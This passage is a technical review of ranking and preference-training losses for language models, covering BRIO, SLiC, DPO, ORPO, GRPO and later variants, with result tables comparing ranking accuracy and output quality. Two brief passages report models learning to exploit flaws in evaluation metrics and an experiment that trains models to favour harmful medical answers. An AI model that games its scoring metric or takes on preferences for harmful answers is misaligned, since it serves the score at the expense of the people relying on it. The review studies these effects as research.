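BART's summaries got worse as the beam widened, and BRIO's got better:

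| Beam size | BART ROUGE-1 | BRIO ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.29 | 47.78 |
| 10 | 43.83 | 47.98 |
| 20 | 43.53 | 48.07 |
| 50 | 43.06 | 48.18 |
| 100 | 42.79 | 48.23 |

This bears on the dispute over whether the model or the search is responsible when highly probable outputs are bad. Liu and colleagues kept beam search the same and changed only the model, and the problem disappeared. The harm therefore comes from searching with a model that ranks its most probable outputs badly, not from the search itself.

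The result doesn't refute Eikema and Aziz, who argued that the most probable output of a maximum likelihood model is a poor guide to the rest of its distribution. BRIO no longer has that distribution, because its training changes the probabilities of the most likely outputs to suit the search. Minimum Bayes risk decoding keeps the model's probabilities and changes how the system chooses an output. Both remove the mismatch, but BRIO needs extra computation only during training, while minimum Bayes risk decoding needs it every time someone uses the model.

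A beam of 100 is also far from an exact search, so BRIO's most probable output could still be a bad summary, just as the translation models' most probable output was often empty. Widening BRIO's beam from 4 to 100 gains only 0.45 points, measured on the same metric used to order its training candidates.

### SLiC without the decoding tricks

Zhao and colleagues compared the components of the procedure on four summarisation datasets, using a PEGASUS model with 500 million parameters. The table gives the relative improvement in average ROUGE over the fine-tuned model. Other settings differ between groups, so the figures are comparable only within a group.

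| Ingredient | Choice | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Rank | 4.27% |
| | Margin scaled by quality | 3.63% |
| | BRIO's list-wise loss | 3.49% |
| | Expected risk | 3.47% |
| Candidates | Beam search | 3.70% |
| | Sampling from the most probable tokens | 3.51% |
| | Diverse beam search | 3.26% |
| Quality score | ROUGE | 3.26% |
| | Similarity of the model's internal states | 3.20% |
| | Similarity of token embeddings | 1.64% |

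The plain rank loss did best, even though it ignores how much better one candidate is than another. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than the size of the differences between them. However, the differences in performance between losses are small compared with the gain from using any of them.

The gain from calibration also depended on the starting model. ROUGE improved by 4.93% when calibration started from the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text, and by 3.96% when it started from the one with the best ROUGE. A good maximum likelihood model thus seems to be a better basis for learning to rank outputs than one already selected for ROUGE.

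Calibration made length normalisation, which had been essential for beam search, almost unnecessary. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, leaving it out lowered ROUGE-1 from 44.74 to 39.37 for the fine-tuned model, but only from 46.49 to 46.44 for the calibrated model. This is good evidence that training on comparisons corrected the model's own bias towards short outputs, which earlier methods had compensated for during the search.

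Calibrated models also produced less repetition. On a dataset of Reddit posts, 0.90% of the fine-tuned model's summaries with length normalisation contained an immediately repeated phrase, compared with 0.03% of the calibrated model's summaries without it. The rate in the reference summaries was 0.09%.

Calibration helped at every model size tested, from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, and the benefit did not obviously shrink as models grew. It varied more between tasks. At 2 billion parameters, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.31 to 47.97 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on the BBC ones. In some cases, a small calibrated model with a wider beam beat a larger model that used more computation. All these models are small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

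### Which candidates, and at what cost

A comparison can only train the model to order outputs that someone has generated. If no candidate resembles the paraphrase "Officers arrested a pair of men", the model gets no direct signal about it and again has to generalise from similar sentences.

Fixed candidates also become less useful as the model changes. Edunov and colleagues note that after a single update, a model may already separate its old candidates perfectly while its current mistakes go uncorrected. Generating new candidates throughout training gave 32.85 BLEU, against 32.44 with a fixed set, but training with the fixed set processed data 26 times as fast. Liu and colleagues tried a compromise, using BRIO to generate a second set of candidates and then training it on those. ROUGE-1 rose only from 47.78 to 48.01, so the first round had produced most of the gain.

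SLiC and the main version of BRIO generate their candidates once, in advance. This still takes considerable computation for a large training set, but using all of it may not be necessary. With only 100 training articles, BRIO raised BART's ROUGE-1 to 45.81 on average, a gain nearly half as large as with the full set.

### Training on the correlation itself

More recent work applies the procedure to large language models. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, train translation models directly on the Pearson correlation between log-probability and quality, which is 1 when one rises in exact proportion to the other. For k candidates, the loss is

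L = −(1/k) × Σ [(zᵢ − μ_z)/σ_z] × [(qᵢ − μ_q)/σ_q]

Here zᵢ is a candidate's log-probability and qᵢ its quality score, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations. Suppose three translations have quality scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and log-probabilities of −10, −12 and −14, which gives a correlation of 0.94. Swapping the log-probabilities of the first two lowers the correlation to 0.76, while swapping those of the last two lowers it to 0.19. Ranking two translations in the wrong order therefore lowers the correlation much more when their quality is very different than when it is similar.

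The correlation stays the same if every log-probability falls by 10, so this loss also needs a term that depends on their absolute values. Wu and colleagues add ordinary cross-entropy on the best-scoring candidate.

They trained on 2,009 English sentences, with 16 translations into each target language from GPT-4o mini. Since another model supplied the candidates, the translations were not limited to what the model in training could already write. A neural metric called CometKiwi-XXL, which scores a translation without a reference, supplied the quality scores. The table shows the results for a model with 13 billion parameters from Tower, a family specialised for translation, averaged over nine languages and scored with two other neural metrics:

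| Training | CometKiwi-XL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Tower's own fine-tuned version | 71.2 | 86.7 |
| Cross-entropy on the best candidates | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| CPO, which compares only the best and worst candidates | 71.9 | 87.1 |
| Correlation loss | 73.8 | 89.3 |

The second row is the most useful control because the source sentences, candidates and metric are the same, but the model learns to imitate only the top-scoring candidate. Nearly all of the improvement over this control must come from information about the other 15 translations, which a single reference does not provide. Results with the correlation loss also kept improving as the number of candidates grew, whereas those with CPO levelled off at about eight.

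Beam search also became much more effective. Before training, beam search with five partial translations in a 7-billion-parameter Tower model did worse than using CometKiwi-XXL to pick the best of 10 samples. After training, it did about as well as picking the best of 100. This agrees with BRIO's result on beam size, and here the translations were scored with COMET, which was not the metric used in training.

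Wu and colleagues also compared the models' log-probabilities with expert ratings of translations. The new loss raised the correlation so much that the probabilities predicted the ratings better than some dedicated quality estimation models did. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters without the new loss improved the translations but hardly changed this correlation, so scale alone did not supply the missing signal in this model family. However, the ratings covered many source sentences, so part of the correlation may reflect which sentences are hard to translate rather than which translation of a given sentence is better.

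### When the metric is wrong

A ranking loss can order outputs only as well as the metric it uses. ROUGE scores the false "Police arrested two women" higher than the accurate paraphrase. If a model correctly gives the paraphrase 0.30 and the falsehood 0.15, a ranking loss based on ROUGE would be 1.193, and training would reverse their order. Cross-entropy does not rank the alternatives at all.

Early experiments showed this dependence. When Edunov and colleagues trained a headline summariser on ROUGE-1, its ROUGE-1 score rose from 36.53 to 36.96, but its score on ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, fell from 18.10 to 17.61. Shen and colleagues trained one translation model on TER, an edit-distance metric. Compared with the maximum likelihood model, it improved on TER but scored slightly lower on BLEU and far lower on a third metric. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) uses expected-risk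 training to analyse the metrics themselves. This is a severe test of a metric, because the model can learn to exploit any flaw that raises the score.

Other results suggest that the gains do not come mainly from exploiting such flaws. Training BRIO on ROUGE raised BERTScore from 27.38 to 32.11, nearly as much as training it on BERTScore itself, which raised it to 32.59. Training SLiC on the similarity of internal states improved ROUGE about as much as training it on ROUGE did.

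Wu and colleagues trained on each of three neural metrics in turn, and each time scores improved on all three. Training on COMET, which compares a translation with a reference, gave the smallest gains, even on COMET. They suggest that such a metric gives low scores to good translations that differ from the reference. If so, the single reference can limit training even when cross-entropy is no longer the main loss, because the metric also depends on that reference.

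The neural metrics are related to one another and may miss the same errors, so human judgments are better evidence. For 200 English–Chinese translations, annotators gave the model trained on correlation an average of 5.49 out of 6 and its predecessor 4.77. The new model won 106 comparisons, lost 32 and tied 62.

*SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) keeps BRIO's training but replaces ROUGE with a score for how much important information a summary contains. A language model breaks each candidate into short statements of fact. A clustering program groups the statements that mean the same thing, and each statement gets points equal to the number of statements in its group. A summary's score is the sum of its points divided by the square root of its length.

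In one experiment, BART was trained on 1,000 articles from each of two sources, with summaries by nine large language models, and tested against human-written references. GPTRank, one of the alternative ranking methods, asks a language model to rank the candidate summaries directly. BLEURT is a neural metric that scores how similar two texts are in meaning.

| Training | CNN/Daily Mail ROUGE-1 | CNN/Daily Mail BLEURT | BBC ROUGE-1 | BBC BLEURT |
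|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 43.8 | 53.3 | 45.3 | 54.2 |
| BRIO with ROUGE | 43.2 | 51.4 | 43.9 | 54.4 |
| BRIO with GPTRank | 43.8 | 51.4 | 44.2 | 54.2 |
| BRIO with SCURank | 44.8 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

SCURank ranked the candidates best on most measures, but it beat maximum likelihood training by at most 1.2 points and was behind on one measure. Ranking by ROUGE lowered ROUGE-1 on both sets of articles. These results support comparisons much less strongly than BRIO's original gain of 3.5 points. The original CNN and Daily Mail references are known to be poor, so comparisons may have had more to correct there. When all the candidates came from a single language model, maximum likelihood training reached only 42.3 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and SCURank reached 44.3. The test sets contained only 54 and 53 articles, so small differences are hard to interpret.

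Asking a language model to rank the candidates was unreliable. When the candidates came in the same order, GPTRank's rankings agreed well between runs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. When the researchers shuffled the candidates, the correlation fell to 0.22, so much of the apparent agreement came from their positions. SCURank, which doesn't depend on position, had a correlation of 0.72. People also preferred summaries from the SCURank model to those from the GPTRank model, but they did not compare either model with one trained by maximum likelihood.

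One weakness of SCURank is that it measures importance by agreement. If six of the nine language models wrongly wrote that police had arrested two women, that statement would earn six points, because the formula doesn't check statements against the article. The score would favour the common error, as maximum likelihood training does when most writers share a misconception.

### An order is not a frequency

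A rank loss with a margin of 0.5 is zero whether the better output is twice as probable as the worse one or a thousand times. It constrains the order of the outputs but doesn't determine how often each should occur. In the example of the 1,000 news articles, cross-entropy settled at 0.7 for wording A and 0.3 for wording B. A rank loss that favours A is zero at those probabilities, but also at 0.99 and 0.01. Expected risk is worse in this respect because it keeps pushing probability towards the single output with the lowest loss.

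Volkovs and colleagues proposed a loss that does specify how probable each output should be. It trains the model towards a target in which each output's probability is proportional to exp(−cost/T), where T is a temperature chosen by the researcher. In their tests on ranking tasks, it outperformed expected risk and every other loss they tried. Reward augmented maximum likelihood later used the same form of target for neural networks. But the target probabilities depend on T. With costs of 0.2 and 0.8, the better output should be 1.8 times as probable as the worse one if T is 1, and 11 times if T is 0.25. The ratio need not match how often people write each output or how often each is correct.

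Beam search needs only the order of the outputs it compares, so a rank loss suits it well. Random sampling and calibration over meanings also depend on how much probability the model gives each output. The cross-entropy term helps to preserve these probabilities, but only at the prefixes of the reference.

Some ways of choosing an answer don't require a full ranking of the outputs. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, point out that the probability of getting at least one correct answer in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability of a correct answer. How the model divides the remaining probability among wrong answers makes no difference. It does matter in a majority vote, where a correct answer with a probability of 0.35 will probably win if its strongest rival has 0.10 and lose if that rival has 0.40.

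They therefore keep cross-entropy on the correct answer and give less weight to problems the model would already solve under the chosen method. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised the share solved at least once in 64 attempts from 59.8% to 67.6%, while single-attempt accuracy fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. For majority votes over 64 answers, the best version scored 26.2% against 23.9%, but the difference is not much larger than each figure's standard error of about two points. Their weight for majority voting assumes the correct answer wins if it gets a fixed number of votes, rather than more votes than its strongest rival, so it still doesn't compare the correct answer with the wrong ones.

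## Do preference training and reinforcement learning teach the ranking?

Human raters can tell when a summary is better than the reference, but ROUGE measures only how closely the two match. Developers of general language models have therefore trained them on people's choices between two responses, and more recently on automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. Both methods provide comparisons between responses, which a single reference can't. But a model can learn to write better responses from these comparisons without learning to give the better of two responses the higher probability.

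### From ROUGE to human preferences

Stiennon and colleagues used human comparisons in two stages. They first trained a separate network, called a reward model, to give the summary that people preferred a higher score r than the one they rejected:

L = −log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋))

Here y₊ is the preferred summary, y₋ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference in scores into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the summariser to produce summaries with high scores without moving too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

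Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used the same comparisons more simply in *SLiC-HF*, keeping SLiC's rank loss and cross-entropy term but replacing ROUGE with human preference.

One version used 64,000 pairs that people had already judged, although other models had written those summaries. The other sampled eight summaries of each Reddit post from the fine-tuned model and ran a tournament between them, with a ranking model trained on the human judgments as referee. The referee agreed with people on 73.23% of held-out pairs. The table shows how often it preferred each system's summary to the human reference:

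| Training | Preferred to the reference | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.96% | 23.6 |
| More SFT, on summaries people preferred | 51.65% | 31.2 |
| More SFT, on the best of eight samples | 65.43% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, on pairs judged by people | 82.92% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF, on ranked samples | 86.21% | 38.0 |

Training on the best of eight samples is the most informative control. It used the same kind of samples and the same referee as the last row, but the model only imitated the winners. Adding the losers improved the result by about 21 points.

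Human judgments are better evidence, because the model that judged the outputs also helped to train the winning system. Raters saw four summaries of each of 100 posts and chose SLiC-HF's 73% of the time, the human reference 13%, and that of each of the two SFT models 5%. The preference for SLiC-HF remained when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. ROUGE-1 fell slightly, from 35.1 to 34.5, as expected when the reference no longer defines quality.

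These tests judged what the model wrote. They did not check how it ranked two given summaries.

### What the DPO loss compares

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also trains on pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss is

L = −log σ(β log[P(y₊)/P₀(y₊)] − β log[P(y₋)/P₀(y₋)])

P is the model in training, and P₀ is a frozen copy from before DPO. Each logarithm measures how much training has changed one response's probability. It is zero at the start, positive if the probability has risen and negative if it has fallen. The loss decreases as the preferred response's logarithm rises relative to the rejected one's. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps P close to P₀, and a smaller β allows larger changes.

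Suppose the starting model gives the accurate paraphrase "Officers arrested a pair of men" a probability of 0.15 and the false "Police arrested two women" 0.30. Because neither probability has changed yet, the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693, and it would be the same if the model had started with the accurate sentence more probable. If training changes the probabilities to 0.16 and 0.28, the loss falls to 0.686, but the false sentence is still far more probable.

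Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, therefore distinguish ranking accuracy from reward accuracy. Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct if the preferred response's probability has grown by a larger factor than the rejected one's, relative to the starting model. The model in the example gets the pair right by reward accuracy but wrong by ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because people sample responses from the model's probabilities, not from how much those probabilities have changed.

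The strength of the DPO gradient also doesn't depend directly on whether the model ranks a pair correctly. The gradient pushes the two log-probabilities apart with strength βσ(β(g_l − g_w)), where g_w and g_l are the preferred and rejected responses' gains in log-probability over the reference model. Both gains are zero at the start of training, so the strength is β/2 for every pair, including those the model ranks wrongly.

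### ORPO's odds ratio

ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues, drops the frozen copy and combines SFT and preference training in one stage:

L = cross-entropy on y₊ + λ × (−log σ(log[odds(y₊)/odds(y₋)]))

The odds of a response are p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If p is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.667. Their ratio is 1.5, and the second term is 0.511 before weighting, or 0.916 if the two values of p are swapped. The term is below 0.693 only when p is higher for the preferred response, so it does supervise the order. The factor that scales its gradient is also larger when the order is wrong, at 0.6 in this example compared with 0.4 when the order is correct.

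Hong and colleagues gave the term a small weight λ, between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. They tested the models with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares each response with one from an older model, text-davinci-003. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, won 48.37% of comparisons after SFT, 50.63% after SFT and DPO, and 71.80% after ORPO. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters won 81.26% after ORPO, about the same as the official chat version with 13 billion parameters (81.09%).

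Their DPO baseline may have been weak, however, because in the same setup, SFT followed by DPO left Llama-2 producing outputs that they could not evaluate. As with SLiC-HF, the AlpacaEval scores measure the quality of the responses a model generates, which can improve without its ranking of existing responses improving as much.

### Comparing a group of sampled answers

Reinforcement learning compares answers that the model itself has just written. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, comes from a 2024 paper on the mathematics model DeepSeekMath. In *SLIME* (2026), Afanasyev and Iov give its central formula. For a group of answers to one prompt, each with a reward r, an answer's advantage is

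A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

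This does compare alternatives, but coarsely. A wrong answer with one arithmetic slip gets the same advantage as nonsense, and a clear proof gets the same advantage as a clumsy one. Graded scores carry more information. For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give advantages of 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. Even then, the aim is a high average reward, which a model can achieve by putting nearly all its probability on one good answer. Expected-risk training of translation models has the same optimum.

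GRPO also learns only from answers that it samples, which favours answers that are already probable. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) tests this on the first 800 problems in a training set by comparing the probability of each correct solution before and after GRPO. Solutions that started out probable were more likely to gain probability, and the rarest correct solutions rarely gained any. A correct but unusual solution can therefore stay far down the ranking after training.

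Length can also affect the size of the updates. As *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. If a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer are both correct, each token of the short one gets ten times the weight. Correct answers then push the model towards shorter answers, and wrong ones push it away from very short answers. In ordinary GRPO the two effects roughly balance, so the overall effect on training is small. In GSPO, a variant that works with whole-sequence probabilities, correct answers come to outweigh wrong ones, and responses tend to get shorter.

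### How well preference-trained models ranked in 2024

Chen and colleagues tested whether preference training had taught models the ranking. They took about 1,000 examples from each of several common preference datasets and checked whether models gave the preferred response the higher probability. Most of the preference-trained models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, did so for fewer than 60% of the examples.

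Chance is not 50% on every dataset. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and they counted an example as correct only if the model put all four in the right order, which random guessing achieves about 4% of the time. The results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several raters per pair, are easier to interpret:

| Model | Accuracy, corrected for length | Accuracy, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 42% |
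| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 42% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 40% |

The uncorrected figures are below chance, probably because people tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower sequence probabilities. With the correction, the models did only slightly better than chance.

The models used as starting points for preference training also ranked poorly, except on one synthetic dataset. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred responses alone, and ranking accuracy did not increase significantly. They did not find this surprising, since the models learned nothing about how the preferred responses compared with the rejected ones. The result is consistent with Hong and colleagues' pilot.

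Chen and colleagues found that DPO corrected few of the ranking mistakes models made before training. They used it to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. When held-out loss was lowest, each model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly. DPO had mostly widened the gap between the two responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

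They also worked out how low the loss must go to correct a misranked pair. If c is the log odds of the worse response over the better one under the starting model, the order is right only when the loss is at or below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.659 to correct 2-to-1 odds, and to 0.489 to correct 100-to-1 odds. Odds can be far more extreme for long responses. If two responses of 200 tokens differ by an average of 0.25 in log-probability per token, c is 50 and the loss must fall to 0.007. A model's average loss can fall a great deal without reaching the level needed to correct such a pair.

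### When the ideal policy is still wrong

Better optimisation would not correct every pair. Chen and colleagues derive the policy, meaning the model's distribution over responses, that would result from optimising DPO or RLHF perfectly. If a share a of raters prefers y₊, and the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, then

P\*(y₊)/P\*(y₋) = [P₀(y₊)/P₀(y₋)] × [a/(1 − a)]^(1/β)

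The ideal policy's odds for the better response equal the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose the starting model makes the worse response 100 times as likely as the better one, 60% of raters prefer the better one, and β is 0.1. The raters' odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 57.7. The ideal policy's odds are then 0.01 × 57.7, or about 0.58, so the worse response is still about 1.7 times as likely as the better one, down from 100 times.

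A slightly larger majority would reverse the order, since 61.4% of raters is just enough to overcome odds of 100 to 1. A smaller β would also reverse it. With β at 0.05, the same 60% majority gives odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the better response. But β keeps the model close to its starting point, where it learned to write fluently, so lowering β risks making the model less fluent.

The formula also depends on knowing the true share of raters who prefer each output, but most preference datasets record only a single judgment or the majority's choice. Chen and colleagues warn against treating one vote as unanimous agreement, which would make the target odds infinite and overturn any initial ranking.

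On AlpacaFarm, the ideal policies had a calculated median accuracy of 73% to 99% across a range of values of β, depending on the model and the length correction. The actual models fell short of these medians by 19 to 59 percentage points. Most of the failure in 2024 therefore came from models not reaching the optimum, and a smaller part came from the limits of the optimum itself.

### Ranking well and writing well

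Chen and colleagues say that they do not advocate ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. A model could rank other people's responses very accurately and still write badly, as BRIO did when trained with the ranking loss alone. They use ranking accuracy to find out what preference training does, partly because many preference training methods were designed to improve ranking accuracy.

The usual measure of quality is win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's response to another system's. Chen and colleagues tracked win rate and ranking accuracy during DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses. Both rose while the model's parameters were still close to their starting values. As the parameters moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. Chen and colleagues suspect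 that widening the gap in probability between the given responses eventually damages the model's ability to generate text, which it acquired mainly in pretraining.

These models were trained on only one dataset, and most of the analysis concerns training examples, so it provides less evidence about how a model ranks responses to new prompts.

### How both probabilities can fall

DPO can put a pair in the right order and still make the preferred response less probable. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's probability from 0.4 to 0.2 and the rejected one's from 0.1 to 0.01. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616 because the rejected response's probability shrank by a larger factor. The combined probability of all other outputs grows from 0.50 to 0.79, and the pair provides no information about whether those outputs are good.

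Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, explain why the rejected response tends to dominate. A probability's logarithm changes fastest when the probability is near zero. Lowering the rejected response's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 changes its logarithm by 0.69, while raising the preferred one's from 0.40 to 0.45 changes its logarithm by only 0.12. The loss can also approach its minimum if the rejected response's probability goes to zero, even if the preferred one's stays at almost any value above zero. They confirmed in experiments with a real language model that DPO moved towards such solutions.

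The formula allows the preferred response's probability to fall but does not by itself cause the fall. The model uses the same parameters for both responses, and the responses often share facts, phrases and reasoning steps, so an update against the rejected response can also reduce the probability of the preferred one. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found the problem particularly when the two responses differed in only a few tokens.

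GRPO has the same weakness. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) uses the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where the probability of a correct answer falls or hardly rises after training. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) proves that, in models that use tools such as search engines, the harm to correct answers grows when the wrong answers are already improbable and when the model represents them much like the correct ones. Improbable wrong answers also strengthen the squeezing effect.

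### Repairs that protect the preferred response

An obvious fix is to add a cross-entropy term on the preferred response, as SLiC and ORPO do. Cho and colleagues show that the weight of this term is hard to set in DPO. With common settings, β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, cross-entropy pushes up the preferred response's probability at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and its share of the gradient grows as DPO's gradient shrinks. Training then resembles SFT on the preferred responses. With a weight of 0.1 or less, the original problem remains. DPO-Positive instead adds a penalty when the preferred response's probability falls below its starting value, but the model can still lower the loss by driving the rejected response's probability toward zero.

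Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the model can lower the loss by making the rejected response less likely. It replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and starting probabilities. If the mixture is half and half and the starting probability is 0.1, the mixed value cannot fall below 0.05. Once it reaches that floor, the model can lower the loss only by making the preferred response more likely. They prove that, for a single pair and a half-and-half mixture, the preferred response keeps at least half its starting probability as long as every step lowers the loss. But the loss is lowest when the preferred response has a probability of 1, which is again a one-point target.

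SLIME, the method of Afanasyev and Iov, has three terms:

- An anchor adds cross-entropy on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.1.
- A floor penalises very low probabilities for individual tokens of the rejected response, which may be perfectly good grammar or valid reasoning. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.14 for a token with probability 0.5 and about 21 for one with probability 0.01.
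- A margin loss pushes the two responses apart until their log-probabilities differ by 1.5, and then becomes zero.

The margin applies to the model's own probabilities, with no frozen copy, so it supervises the order directly. Afanasyev and Iov compared SLIME with DPO and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that also drops the frozen copy and compares average log-probabilities per token. The table gives scores on two tests that language models grade, MT-Bench and then Arena-Hard:

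| Model | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.56 / 7.5 | 4.92 / 11.1 | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.49 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 / 32.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.93 / 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.71 / 7.6 | 5.15 / 11.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

On Gemma, removing the anchor lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, and removing the floor lowered it to 5.74. Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's collapse on Arena-Hard to falling probabilities for good responses. This explanation is plausible, but they report only benchmark scores, not the probabilities or ranking accuracy needed to confirm it.

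DPO penalises the whole of a rejected response, although a rejected solution to a mathematics problem may contain correct calculations and one wrong step. GAW-PO, which Dutulescu and colleagues published in October 2026, scales this penalty separately for each token. It computes the parameter change that would make each rejected token more probable. If this change points in the same direction as the one that favours preferred responses, penalising the token would do harm, so the method reduces the penalty. The penalty weights range from 0.27 for the most helpful tokens to 0.73 for the most harmful.

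Dutulescu and colleagues trained the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B on about 209,000 preference pairs. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 39.86 to 41.02 with DPO and to 41.99 with GAW-PO. GAW-PO scored higher than DPO on the BBH reasoning tasks (49.81 against 45.45) but lower on the GPQA science questions (29.76 against 33.26), where it also scored below the SFT model. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse than GAW-PO's weights, so the benefit did not come just from a weaker penalty.

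DPO did best at a β of 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002, while GAW-PO did best at 0.002, with an average of 47.82. Under the ideal-policy formula, reversing a confident mistake requires a small β. At 0.002, a majority of 50.3% would be enough to overturn odds of 100 to 1. A method that stays stable at that value could in principle correct many more rankings than ordinary DPO, but Dutulescu and colleagues did not measure whether GAW-PO does.

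### Measurements since 2024

*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) introduces a method designed to raise ranking accuracy. The method builds on SimPO, which requires the same margin for every pair. AMaPO instead sets a large margin for pairs the model ranks wrongly and none for those it already ranks well, so that training concentrates on mistakes.

They tested ranking on RM-Bench, which separates quality from style. The preferred response has the better style in easy pairs, an equal style in normal pairs and the worse style in hard pairs. For Llama 3 8B, which had been through SFT before preference training, the accuracies were:

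| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.6% | 57.4% | 15.0% | 54.6% |
| SimPO | 87.5% | 60.2% | 23.3% | 56.9% |
| AMaPO | 87.8% | 62.6% | 25.4% | 58.6% |

The averages are close to what Chen and colleagues found, but the DPO model's accuracy on hard pairs was 15%, far below chance. It therefore usually gave the better-styled response the higher probability even when that response was worse. Preference training had not removed this bias, and AMaPO reduced it only a little.

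Results were better on UltraFeedback, which supplied the training prompts. On examples like those seen in training, accuracy ranged from 65% to 82% for DPO and from 77% to 84% for AMaPO, depending on the model. These figures are hard to compare with earlier ones because Deng and colleagues treat raw and length-corrected comparisons as equivalent, although dividing by length can reverse a ranking. Raising AMaPO's own scaling constant produced a familiar trade-off, in which ranking accuracy and win rate improved and then declined while the most typical probability of preferred responses fell.

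The most recent measurement, in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, October 2026), used longer rankings. Haldar, Xing and Song collected five responses to each prompt from models of different strengths, ordered them with a reward model, and kept only prompts where the scores were clearly separated. Their method, f-RPO, raises responses in proportion to how many others they beat and penalises lower-ranked ones, with the largest penalties for those furthest below. It still compares each response with a frozen copy of the model, so their theorem guarantees the right order only if β is small enough to overcome the starting model's bias, which agrees with the earlier formula.

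On 369 new prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B ranked 48.6% of pairs correctly before training, 52.2% after a version of DPO for ranked lists, and 56.6% after the best version of f-RPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 67.9%, 68.5% and 70.0%. All six figures are corrected for length. The larger model had acquired most of its ability to rank these responses before the experiment's preference training, which added at most about two points.

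Even 70% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model would also score 70% if it always put the worst response last and guessed the order of the other four. The worst response was usually the one that came from a much weaker model. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the full order of the five responses for only about 5% of prompts after f-RPO, compared with 3% before and 0.8% by chance.

The results also support Chen and colleagues' caution about quality. Of two versions of f-RPO for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the one that ranked slightly worse (55.4% against 56.6%) wrote better responses. A judge preferred its responses to those of the untrained model 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the other version.

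Part of the difficulty may be that a language model's sequence probabilities must reflect every choice of wording as well as the preference, while a reward model's score only has to express the preference. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 pairs in which the favoured answer was the harmful one. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the harmful answer the higher length-corrected probability in 16% of medical test pairs. Training on medical pairs raised this to 57% with SFT and 69% with DPO. A reward model built from the same language model and trained on the same pairs preferred the harmful answer 99% of the time.

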